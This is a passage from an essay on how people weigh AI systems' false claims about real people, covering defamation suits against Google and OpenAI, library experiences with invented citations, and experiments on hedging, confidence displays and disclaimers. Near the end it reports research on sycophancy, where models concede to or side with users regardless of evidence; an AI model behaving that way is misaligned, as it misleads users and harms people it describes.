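A patron who starts out 90% sure that the record exists could therefore reasonably still believe in it after hearing that the librarian found nothing. The mistake is probably starting at 90%, which is reasonable for a footnote in a scholarly book but too high for a chatbot's citation of an obscure archive. If the librarian learns that the reference came from a chatbot, explaining why that matters may persuade the patron more effectively than a second search would.

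Falls also expects her library will have to tell users that it must limit the time it spends on verification. That limit would make the librarian's answer weaker evidence. If a shorter search would find only 30% of real records, a patron who was 90% sure a record existed would still be 86% sure after the search failed.

Paul also quotes a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that generative AI tools always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. This is overstated, since chatbots do sometimes reply that they found nothing. But patrons have no reason to bring those replies to a librarian, and they can often find real books without help, so librarians see a higher share of invented references than chatbots produce overall. Librarians may therefore form too low an opinion of chatbots in general and still be right to doubt the references patrons bring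 them.

These accounts don't show patrons believing an AI over a librarian. Kristan's patrons hadn't realised that the books were made up, a mistake a librarian could correct by telling them. Falls complained about the work of checking, not about people who rejected the result.

### Wolf River Electric's customers

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says in its complaint against Google, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), that a customer heard it deny an AI's claim and left anyway. This is an allegation by a party seeking damages.

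In September 2024, employees found that Google's AI answers included a claim that the state attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, he had never sued the company. He had sued other solar businesses in 2022 and four solar lenders in 2024, and the AI answers linked Wolf River to one case or the other, depending on the search. One answer wrongly described it as a lender. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

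The first answer listed four sources. A notice from the attorney general and a local news story didn't mention Wolf River, and a newspaper article and a customer review didn't mention the attorney general suing it. A reader who opened the links could have found the list of defendants and seen that Wolf River wasn't on it. This check would have worked less well for MacIsaac, because his surname did appear in the court reports.

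The complaint lists five customers from the nine days before the company's lawyer signed the summons:

| Date in March 2025 | What the customer did | Value of the work | Did the customer hear a denial first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ended a contract, mentioning lawsuits he had found on Google | $39,680 | Not stated |
| 4 March | Turned down a proposal after research online | $26,400 | Not stated |
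| 5 March | Sent a sales representative a screenshot of the false claim | Not stated | Not stated |
| 5 March | Ended a contract after the chief executive said the claim was false | $150,000 | Yes |
| 11 March | A non-profit ended two projects, citing lawsuits with the attorney general's office | $174,044 | Not stated |

The clearest example of a person's account being overridden is the customer with the $150,000 contract, who raised the claim with the company, got an answer from its chief executive and still cancelled. But the customer may not have thought Google more credible than the chief executive. Suppose the reassurance had lowered the customer's estimate of the chance that the lawsuit was real to 20%, and a dishonest installer would cost them $60,000. The expected loss would be $12,000, so it would make sense to choose another installer that charged $10,000 more.

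The denial was also weak evidence by itself, since a dishonest company would have denied it too. A call to the attorney general's office could have settled the matter. The complaint doesn't record whether anyone suggested calling.

The false claim may also have produced what looked like evidence for itself. Google's text advised readers who felt misled to contact the attorney general. Wolf River says several customers filed complaints, and it blames Google for them. A Reddit user also repeated the claim about the lawsuit in February 2025. Someone who later found the complaints and the Reddit post might mistake them for independent confirmation, just as each Horizon conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon caught thieves.

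PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024 and that former customers then explained what they had read. The company would have no such evidence about people who saw the claim and never called.

The amount of harm is therefore hard to establish. The customers in the table account for about $390,000. In a March 2025 letter, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June it was estimating damages of $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). These figures may cover different losses, but the large ones must depend mostly on estimates about people the complaint doesn't describe.

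Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. His ruling did not examine the customers' reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

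### Three rulings on false claims by AI systems

Courts in Georgia, Munich and Delaware have considered who counts as the speaker when an AI system makes a false claim, whether readers would believe the claim, and whether a disclaimer matters.

In the Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

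The Munich case concerned two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one company's online shop together with the German word for "scam". In January 2026, these searches produced AI Overviews that accused the company of dishonest practices. On 28 May, a regional court issued an interim order for Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

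On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Starbuck complains of 22 statements Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and claims about a criminal record and a nonexistent ex-wife. Adams had to assume his allegations were true, so her ruling establishes only that he may try to prove them. Google doesn't contend the statements were accurate.

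Claims Journal's article on the ruling, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), mistakenly presents the suit as being about Bard, a Google chatbot from 2023. Adams treats Bard's statements as background, not as the defamation Starbuck is suing over.

### Who is speaking

Only the Munich court (LG München I) decided whether AI Overviews are Google's own statements, and it held that they are. German law usually treats a search engine as a guide to what other people have written. The operator can't be expected to check every page, so it has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons for treating an AI Overview differently.

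The Overviews organised and reworded the material. They opened with "yes", although the search wasn't phrased as a question, then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. They also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source was a law firm's warning about another business, and it didn't mention the publishers. Google alone controlled the system that combined the material. Although Google can't investigate every web page, it can compare an Overview with the pages it cites.

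The court was also concerned that the publishers would have nobody to hold responsible if the accusation wasn't Google's, because the law firm had written nothing about them. Williams and Bayne raised this difficulty for the idea that a company speaks through its chatbot, since nobody at Google needs to have believed the claim. The court avoided it by holding the company that offers and controls the system responsible, whatever its staff believed.

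*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, and the theory may not survive. A Google spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and announced an appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A Berlin court ruled on AI search within days of the Munich decision, and *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) presents the two rulings as part of an emerging debate.

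The American courts did not need to settle the point. In *Walters*, OpenAI won on other grounds. In Starbuck's case, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the "murky waters" beyond that.

### Whether readers would believe the claim

In a brief to a federal judge in Illinois, Google argued that its AI Overviews couldn't have defamed a man, because the disclaimers meant that ordinary users wouldn't take the overviews as conveying facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). It made a milder argument in Munich, saying that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links.

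The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) compared an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court thought an Overview also made sense by itself and readers would normally see no reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to open every link.

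This last point is a good one, because an Overview saves time only for people who believe at least some of it without checking. But the court applied a legal standard about a reasonable reader and cited no survey or experiment. Experimental evidence fits the court's view better than Google's stronger claim. In Jones and colleagues' study, for instance, students read that their adviser might not always be correct and still usually adopted its answer when they were unsure. But they were answering physics and probability questions, not judging a publisher's honesty.

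According to Adams's summary of Google's account, the court in *Walters* asked what a reasonable reader would have believed and what the actual reader did believe. The answer to the first question depends heavily on the setting, since a journalist examining a lawsuit has more reason to check a claim than someone choosing a solar installer. The second question made Walters's case particularly hard to win, because the only person known to have received the accusation had rejected it.

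Under Delaware law, a statement can be defamatory even if nobody believed it, as long as a third party would understand it as damaging. Starbuck nevertheless describes two people who came to him about the AI's claims. A woman asked whether women really had accused him of assault, and someone else said they believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Adams infers that neither had dismissed the claims at once. The organisers apparently didn't give MacIsaac a chance to respond, but both of these people gave Starbuck one. The opinion doesn't record whether his answer convinced them.

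### A chatbot's claim about its own audience

Starbuck's suit also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, which he offered to show that other people had received the false statements. Google, which is in a position to know whether this happened, objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up.

Adams let the allegation stand because, at this stage, it only had to be possible. She reasoned that the system might keep track of its users and might have reported the number correctly. For the same reason, she accepted an alleged admission that Google had deliberately built in a bias against Starbuck.

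Google has better access to both facts than the chatbot does, because it keeps the usage records and its staff built the system. A chatbot normally can't check such records, so asking it is little better than asking ChatGPT who wrote the Texas essays. But Google has an obvious motive to deny the admissions, so its word isn't enough either. In the next stage of the case, Starbuck's lawyers can ask for the records.

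### What disclaimers do

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Walters didn't rebut expert testimony about the warnings that ChatGPT's users see. The ruling also relied on the lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

The Munich Regional Court I did not excuse Google on the ground that people generally know AI makes mistakes. It found that the Overviews themselves contained no hint that they might be unreliable, and held that a company remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. Adams postponed the issue because nobody had yet shown which disclaimers had appeared, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

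The placement and wording of a disclaimer can matter a great deal. Wolf River Electric says that its customers had to click "Show more" to see a notice calling generative AI "experimental". The notice also advised people to consult a professional for legal advice, which was not relevant to people shopping for solar panels.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The journalist in *Walters* had chosen to use a chatbot and was examining its answers, whereas the people searching for the publisher were using a search engine. The law also differs, because an American public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, while a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault.

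### When the person concerned has already complained

Under the American rule about knowledge, a denial is useful even if it persuades no readers, because a company has more difficulty pleading ignorance once the person concerned has told it that a claim is false.

Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023, in a public post. An employee corresponded with him and wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help, failed and resigned. He sent further letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 disputed statements dates from 14 August. Adams treats the letters as possible evidence that Google knew about the problem and did nothing, although she hasn't read them.

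The publishers' complaint in Munich also moved slowly. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar Overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

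In court, Google said it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected to that business. According to So, the publishers gave sworn statements that they weren't. That made their denial riskier to fake than an ordinary one. But Google didn't have to decide whether to believe them. LG München I pointed out that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources, and it would have found that the law firm's article didn't mention the publishers. Even someone who gives a denial no weight as evidence can use it to identify which claim to check.

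James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. One overview attributed this to Wikipedia, although he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of his defamation suit against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

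### What incidents can't show

Few of these incidents reveal what people did after hearing both sides:

| Incident | Who heard the human account | What happened next | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for invented books | Patrons who asked a librarian | Not reported | Librarians |
| Wolf River's $150,000 contract | The customer | The customer cancelled | The company |
| Wolf River's other four customers | Not stated | Two cancelled, one turned down a proposal, and one outcome isn't stated | The company |
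| Claims about Starbuck | Two people who approached him | Not reported | Starbuck |
| Claims about the Munich publishers | Google | A similar Overview appeared eight days later | The publishers and the court |

Only the $150,000 customer clearly heard the account of the person concerned and acted on the AI's claim anyway. If the allegation is accurate, it shows that this can happen, but not how often. Suppose ten customers reject a company's denial and the company's lawyers list all ten in the complaint. The complaint would look the same whether those ten were half of the 20 customers who had asked about the AI's claim or 1% of 1,000.

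Cases in which people believed the human mostly go unrecorded. If a customer calls Wolf River, accepts the chief executive's word and has the panels installed, the company has no loss to report in a complaint. The journalist in *Walters* is an exception, but his disbelief became public only because Walters sued, even though the accusation had persuaded nobody.

Incidents also normally become news because the AI was wrong. If an installer is facing a lawsuit but denies it, a customer who trusts the AI Overview and goes elsewhere has made a good decision, and no reporter or court will hear of it. Reported incidents therefore can't establish whether people who believe an AI over a denial are usually making a mistake.

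The people who report incidents also have interests. Wolf River needs to show that customers left because of Google, and it says in its complaint that there is "no doubt" about this. But Google's text cited customer reviews as well as the invented lawsuit, and a customer may have disliked the reviews, found a cheaper offer or wanted a polite excuse. Google has an equally strong interest in saying that its errors are rare and that nobody relies on them. Librarians have less at stake, though they too have an interest in the public valuing their work.

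Lawsuits are also a small and unusual sample. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years. A person needs money, time and a fairly serious accusation to sue, so a false claim about someone's former employer is unlikely to reach a judge. The law also affects what court papers contain, because a plaintiff under the test in *Walters* has to find a reader who believed the claim, while a case in Delaware can succeed without one.

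Libraries could provide much better evidence with little effort. Staff could record every request for a source that a chatbot had suggested, whether the source existed, what they told the patron and whether the patron accepted the answer. The log would include patrons who believed the librarian and cases where the chatbot was right. It would cover only people who came to ask, but it would show how often they accepted the librarian's answer.

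## How wording changes what people believe

The Munich court thought readers of an AI Overview would normally see no reason to check it, but more cautious wording might give them one. Researchers have tested several kinds of wording, mostly by showing people an AI system's answer and asking how much they believe it. Nobody in these experiments disputed the answer from firsthand knowledge, so the results apply best to a reader who has heard only from the AI system, such as an organiser who hasn't yet called the musician.

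### Calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. Suppose it makes 100 claims about people and 70 are true. If it says it is 90% sure of each claim, its confidence is 20 points too high. It would be perfectly calibrated if it said "70% sure" each time, but a reader still couldn't tell which 30 claims are false.

A more useful assistant might label 60 of the claims "90% sure", of which 54 are true, and the other 40 "40% sure", of which 16 are true. This assistant is also perfectly calibrated, and its labels let the reader see which claims to check first.

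Researchers measure these two qualities separately. For calibration, they group claims by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Researchers often measure the ability to separate true claims from false ones with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

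| Confidence attached to the 100 claims | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 claims, 40% for 40 | 0 | 0.79 |

An assistant that writes "I may be wrong" after every claim is like the assistant in the second row. The hedge appears with true and false claims alike, as does Google's notice under its AI Overviews, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

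### What a model's numbers show and what readers see

A language model assigns a probability to its answer, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence. Readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information is lost. In the study, 301 participants in the United States read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

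The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the overestimate might be smaller for everyday questions.

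In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence followed the wording. They were also more confident in longer answers, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

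The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of data they had already collected, not a trial of an assistant that chose its wording this way. The matched wording also didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know a better one. Unlike those participants, a reader who doubts a claim about a musician can ask the musician.

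### Reversing a view and moving within it

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of change in belief, because people can become much more suspicious of someone without concluding that the person is guilty. A belief switch means crossing the midpoint, from thinking a claim is probably false to thinking it is probably true, or the reverse. A belief shift is the number of points a person moves towards the AI's position, and is negative if they move away.

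Suppose a concert organiser thinks there is a 20% chance that a musician has a criminal conviction, and an AI system then reports one. If the organiser's estimate rises to 55%, they have switched to thinking a conviction is more likely than not. A rise to 45% is a shift of 25 points without a switch. The organiser might cancel the concert in either case, so an experiment that counted only switches could miss much of the harm.

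The 304 participants each rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each statement, and rated the statement again. They couldn't choose exactly 50. Responses with little detail cited one source and gave one fact, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly").

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position | Participants' rating of its influence (0–100) |
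|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

More detail produced larger shifts and more switches. People with weak initial opinions, like most readers of a claim about a stranger, moved further. Plain responses produced more switches than hedged ones, but emphatic responses didn't reliably do so. Emphatic responses did move people further than hedged ones, which fits earlier work cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers. But the plain tone, the model's default, moved people furthest, so deleting words such as "undoubtedly" from an AI summary would probably do little to protect the person it describes.

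In the factual half of the study, the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this, so moving towards its position made them more accurate. The share on the correct side rose from 63% to 80%. Hedging reduced this benefit. Across both kinds of task, people moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged responses and 17.6% of plain ones. The experiment can't show whether hedges would have protected people from false claims, because it included no claims that the researchers could mark as false.

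### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

An AI can hedge in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but"). *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) compared the two in an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, people agreed with them less and answered more accurately themselves, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

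Later tests haven't established that it matters much whether a chatbot says "I" or "the system". At Aalborg University, three students had 24 people answer yes/no questions with a chatbot that used phrases such as "I'm sure that", "I think maybe" or "The system may have found that". Expressing certainty made the chatbot seem more competent, while the choice between "I" and "the system" had a more mixed effect. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), which had 2,165 participants, answers using "I" seemed more accurate than those using "the system", but only in one context.

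For a claim about a person, a better reason to avoid the impersonal form is that it suggests the facts are in dispute. "It's not clear whether he has a conviction" gives that impression even though the facts may be clear to the man himself and to the court that holds the records. "I'm not sure whether he has a conviction" correctly limits the doubt to the assistant.

A mild hedge may also make a wrong answer more appealing. Xu, Song and Lee studied people playing the word game Codenames with an AI system and found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than a high or low level on every measure, regardless of how accurate the system was. This helps designers who want people to like an assistant, but it could hurt someone the assistant wrongly accuses, because hedging may make the accusation more credible.

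### Comparing disclaimers, confidence, sources and explanations

The simplest precaution is a general disclaimer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared one with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health information. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the disclaimer, while the other 384 read cards describing particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer.

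The cards lowered average trust in chatbots from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but people were no more confident about deciding when to use one (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how language models produce errors made no significant difference. Every group had a notice, so the study doesn't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself.

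Confidence levels have an advantage over a general notice because they can differ from claim to claim. In Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 Americans looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. A large gap in displayed confidence made only a small difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. Their ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 with a sign of high confidence, such as "85%", and 3.62 with a sign of low confidence, such as "30%".

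Part of the problem may be that people interpret the number differently. The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reader who believed that could take "85% sure" next to a criminal accusation to mean that somebody had looked up the record.

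The confidence also has to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A question about a little-known person is likely to be hard. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the confidence models report.

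Words such as "likely" carry information about accuracy when models use them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measured how often Alibaba's Qwen model was right when it answered from its training. It was right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers contained no such word, and 59% of those were right.

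A missing hedge is weak evidence that a claim is true. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found that five models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a reader starts with a 40% chance that an answer is wrong, a hedge should raise that to about 60%, but a missing hedge should lower it only to about 36%. The study tested only models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial systems may do better.

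More finely targeted uncertainty signals don't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty about how things were related made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have used the markings as a substitute for checking.

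A named source helps readers check a claim only if they open it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises research in which references raised trust even when they were irrelevant or invented, and trust fell once people checked them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, although they saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. Even when readers can open a source, it may not reveal a mix-up like MacIsaac's.

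Explaining how the assistant reached its claim could expose that kind of mistake, but a long explanation can also just make the answer more impressive, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The most useful thing to include is probably a precise description of what the assistant found. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle. A person described a piece, such as "the pink spiral", to an AI system that could see all the pieces. Several might fit the description, and the person couldn't see which one the system chose.

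The researchers showed 210 participants recorded exchanges between a person and an AI and asked them to judge the AI's choices from the person's position. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and were no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones. In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong choices. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong choices but still 74% of the right ones.

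This is the closest of these experiments to a case of mistaken identity. The person knows which piece they meant, as MacIsaac knows which MacIsaac he is, so a precise description lets them notice a mismatch. But Poelitz and colleagues knew which choices were wrong and used that knowledge to place the hedges. They also tried placing hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance, and concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good.

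### One false sentence, rewritten

Suppose that the musician in the festival example is a fiddler from Halifax called Alan Rourke, who has no convictions. (He is invented.) A search program finds a 2014 newspaper report about the fraud conviction of another Alan Rourke, aged 52, from Corner Brook in Newfoundland. The assistant could word its answer in many ways:

| Wording | Shows that two people may share the name | Shows that the assistant opened no court record | Shows that the fiddler's own account is missing |
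|---|---|---|---|
| "The Halifax fiddler Alan Rourke has a 2014 conviction for fraud." | No | No | No |
| The same sentence, followed by "AI can make mistakes." | No | No | No |
| "I'm not sure, but the Halifax fiddler Alan Rourke has a 2014 conviction for fraud." | No | No | No |
| "There is a 60% chance that the Halifax fiddler Alan Rourke has a 2014 conviction for fraud." | No | No | No |
| "According to a 2014 newspaper report, the Halifax fiddler Alan Rourke has a conviction for fraud." | No | No | No |
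| "A 2014 newspaper report describes the fraud conviction of an Alan Rourke, 52, from Corner Brook. I can't tell whether he is the Halifax fiddler." | Yes | No | No |
| "A newspaper report says that Alan Rourke has a conviction for fraud. I haven't seen a court record." | No | Yes | No |
| "A newspaper report says that Alan Rourke has a conviction for fraud. I haven't seen the fiddler's own account, and nobody may have asked him." | No | No | Yes |

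The version that cites the newspaper for a claim about the fiddler may be the worst, because the newspaper never printed that claim. Readers who trust newspapers will trust the accusation more.

The most useful details in the AI's report are the offender's town and age. The report is much weaker evidence against a musician who shares a name and region with an offender, and an organiser who reads "from Corner Brook" can check whether the two are different people. If the assistant says only "I'm not sure", the organiser has to guess why and may assume that the doubt is about the date or the exact charge.

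Missing evidence needs careful wording too. "The fiddler has not commented" is true, but it suggests he refused to answer questions, because newspapers often use similar wording for people who did. Adding that nobody may have asked him removes that suggestion.

A fuller answer could say, "I found no report that the Halifax fiddler has a conviction. A 2014 newspaper report describes the fraud conviction of an Alan Rourke, 52, from Corner Brook, who may be someone else. I haven't seen a court record or the fiddler's own account."

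An assistant can get most of this right without a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The town is in the newspaper report, and the search program's log shows whether the assistant opened a court record. Developers would need to use the log rather than the assistant's account of what it did.

Models seem to rarely volunteer such details. Sadi and colleagues gave five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that didn't identify its subject. One question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they stated which subject they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, only 5.7% of the time. The researchers had told them to be concise, which may have discouraged such notes. But "Alan Rourke" looks like a complete description,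 so a model might be even less likely to ask which one the user means.

The fuller answer still puts the fiddler's name next to the word "fraud". Because of the sleeper effect, a reader might later remember the fraud and forget Corner Brook. If the user only wanted to know when the fiddler was playing, the assistant should leave the report out.

### The same error in front of many readers

An assistant that confuses the two Rourkes may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks about the fiddler, while a neighbour might tell ten people. That is an argument for holding the assistant to a higher standard. If an organiser asks several neighbours, some will also know that there are two men. But if three organisers ask the same assistant, they may all get the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation when they compare notes. The fiddler could survive losing one booking, but this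 way he might lose them all. He can ask his neighbour to correct the story, but he can't find the assistant's users.

The counterargument is that excessive caution withholds true and useful information on the same scale. A charity choosing a treasurer has good reason to ask about a real fraud conviction. An assistant that never mentions convictions unless it is certain protects the innocent Rourke, but it also withholds the guilty Rourke's conviction from every charity that asks. Sadi and colleagues found that models answered 34.5% of the incomplete questions wrongly and 31.8% correctly, so always asking for clarification would have prevented slightly more wrong answers than the right ones it delayed.

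A larger audience increases both the harm of false claims and the benefit of true ones, so it isn't by itself a reason to say less. It is a much better reason to check more, because one check serves every later reader. Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of being about the wrong man, who would then lose $1 on average for each person who hears it, and a reliable check costs $5. With the neighbour's ten listeners, the expected loss is $4, which is less than the cost of checking. With an assistant's 10,000 readers, the expected loss is $4,000, and the check still costs $5.

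When a check isn't possible, precise wording gives people information that silence would withhold. The charity learns that an Alan Rourke from Corner Brook has a conviction for fraud, and it can ask its applicant where he lived in 2014. The Halifax organiser can ask the fiddler the same question.

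## What an assistant should do when the person concerned disagrees

After the organiser asks the fiddler about Corner Brook, the fiddler may open the same assistant, find the accusation and tell the assistant it is wrong. The assistant then has to reply, and its developer has to decide what the next organiser will see.

An assistant can give way slightly by reporting the person's denial alongside the claim, further by no longer making the claim, or fully by adopting the person's version. It needs much better evidence to write "You have no convictions" than to write "I can't confirm that you have a conviction".

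### The argument for giving way

One argument for giving way goes like this:

1. The person concerned has better access than the assistant to some facts about themselves.
2. The assistant often has no independent way to check those facts.
3. If the assistant is wrong, the person concerned bears most of the cost.
4. So when the person concerned disagrees, the assistant should give way.

The fiddler knows whether he has a conviction, but he could be lying, so his denial lowered the festival's estimate only from 31% to 27%. An assistant also usually can't tell who is typing. The guilty Rourke could pose as the fiddler to clear his name. A rival could pose as the fiddler and confess to the fraud, and an assistant that always believed "the person concerned" would accept the confession.

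Impersonation matters much less if the correction stays inside one conversation. Someone who falsely claims to have written an essay, and explains what it meant, mostly misleads the assistant in that conversation. But such a correction also does little for a man who has been falsely accused. Even if he persuades the assistant, an organiser could get the same accusation from it an hour later. To change what other people see, he needs a procedure outside the conversation, where his identity matters a great deal.

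An assistant that can't find out whether the fiddler has a conviction shouldn't say he has one, but it also has no basis for saying his record is clean. Once he objects, it can often check by comparing his birth date with the one in a court report. But when the disagreement is about someone's feelings or intentions, there may be nothing to look up.

The harm a false accusation can do is a reason for caution even before anyone objects. Suppose a false accusation harms the fiddler nine times as much as a true warning helps the organiser. The assistant should then state the accusation only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. At 31%, it should have kept quiet from the start. If it has a court judgment with a matching birth date, the probability might be 99%, and a denial as weak as the festival's would lower that only to about 98.8%. Such a denial would change the decision only if the initial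 probability were between 90% and about 92%. If the claim were one he had no reason to lie about, such as where he grew up, his denial would change the decision for any initial probability between 90% and 99.8%.

The person concerned also isn't always the one harmed. If Rourke is guilty and talks an assistant out of mentioning his fraud, he may go on to defraud a charity that appoints him treasurer.

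Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence, complicates this. It makes the assistant concede too easily when the fiddler is the user, and too ready to side with an organiser who already suspects him when the organiser is the user. Reasons to defer to the person concerned therefore do not justify deferring to whoever is the user.

The argument justifies accepting most of what people say about their own minds. For facts that others can check, it justifies checking again and dropping any claim the assistant can't support, but not confirming that the person is right.

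### How models weigh a user against other sources

Current models don't follow a rule like this by default. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The sentence was the user's own view, such as "I believe the answer is C", a view attributed to a friend, a professor or a textbook, or the output of a lookup tool.

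Outside sources described as credible changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. When the user backed one wrong answer and such a source backed another, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. The user still had more influence than a friend with no credentials. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that the models were treating the claim as information and not mainly trying to please the user.

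This is discouraging for someone who disputes a search result, because the model receives the report about the other Rourke as tool output and the fiddler's denial as an unsupported remark. However, the users in the experiment had no special knowledge, and the exam questions weren't about their own lives, so it was sensible to prefer a professor's answer.

In the same experiment, when a user merely reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models shifted nearly as much as when the tool really had returned it. A guilty man who claims to have searched the court registry and found nothing may therefore persuade a model more than an innocent man who just says he has no convictions.

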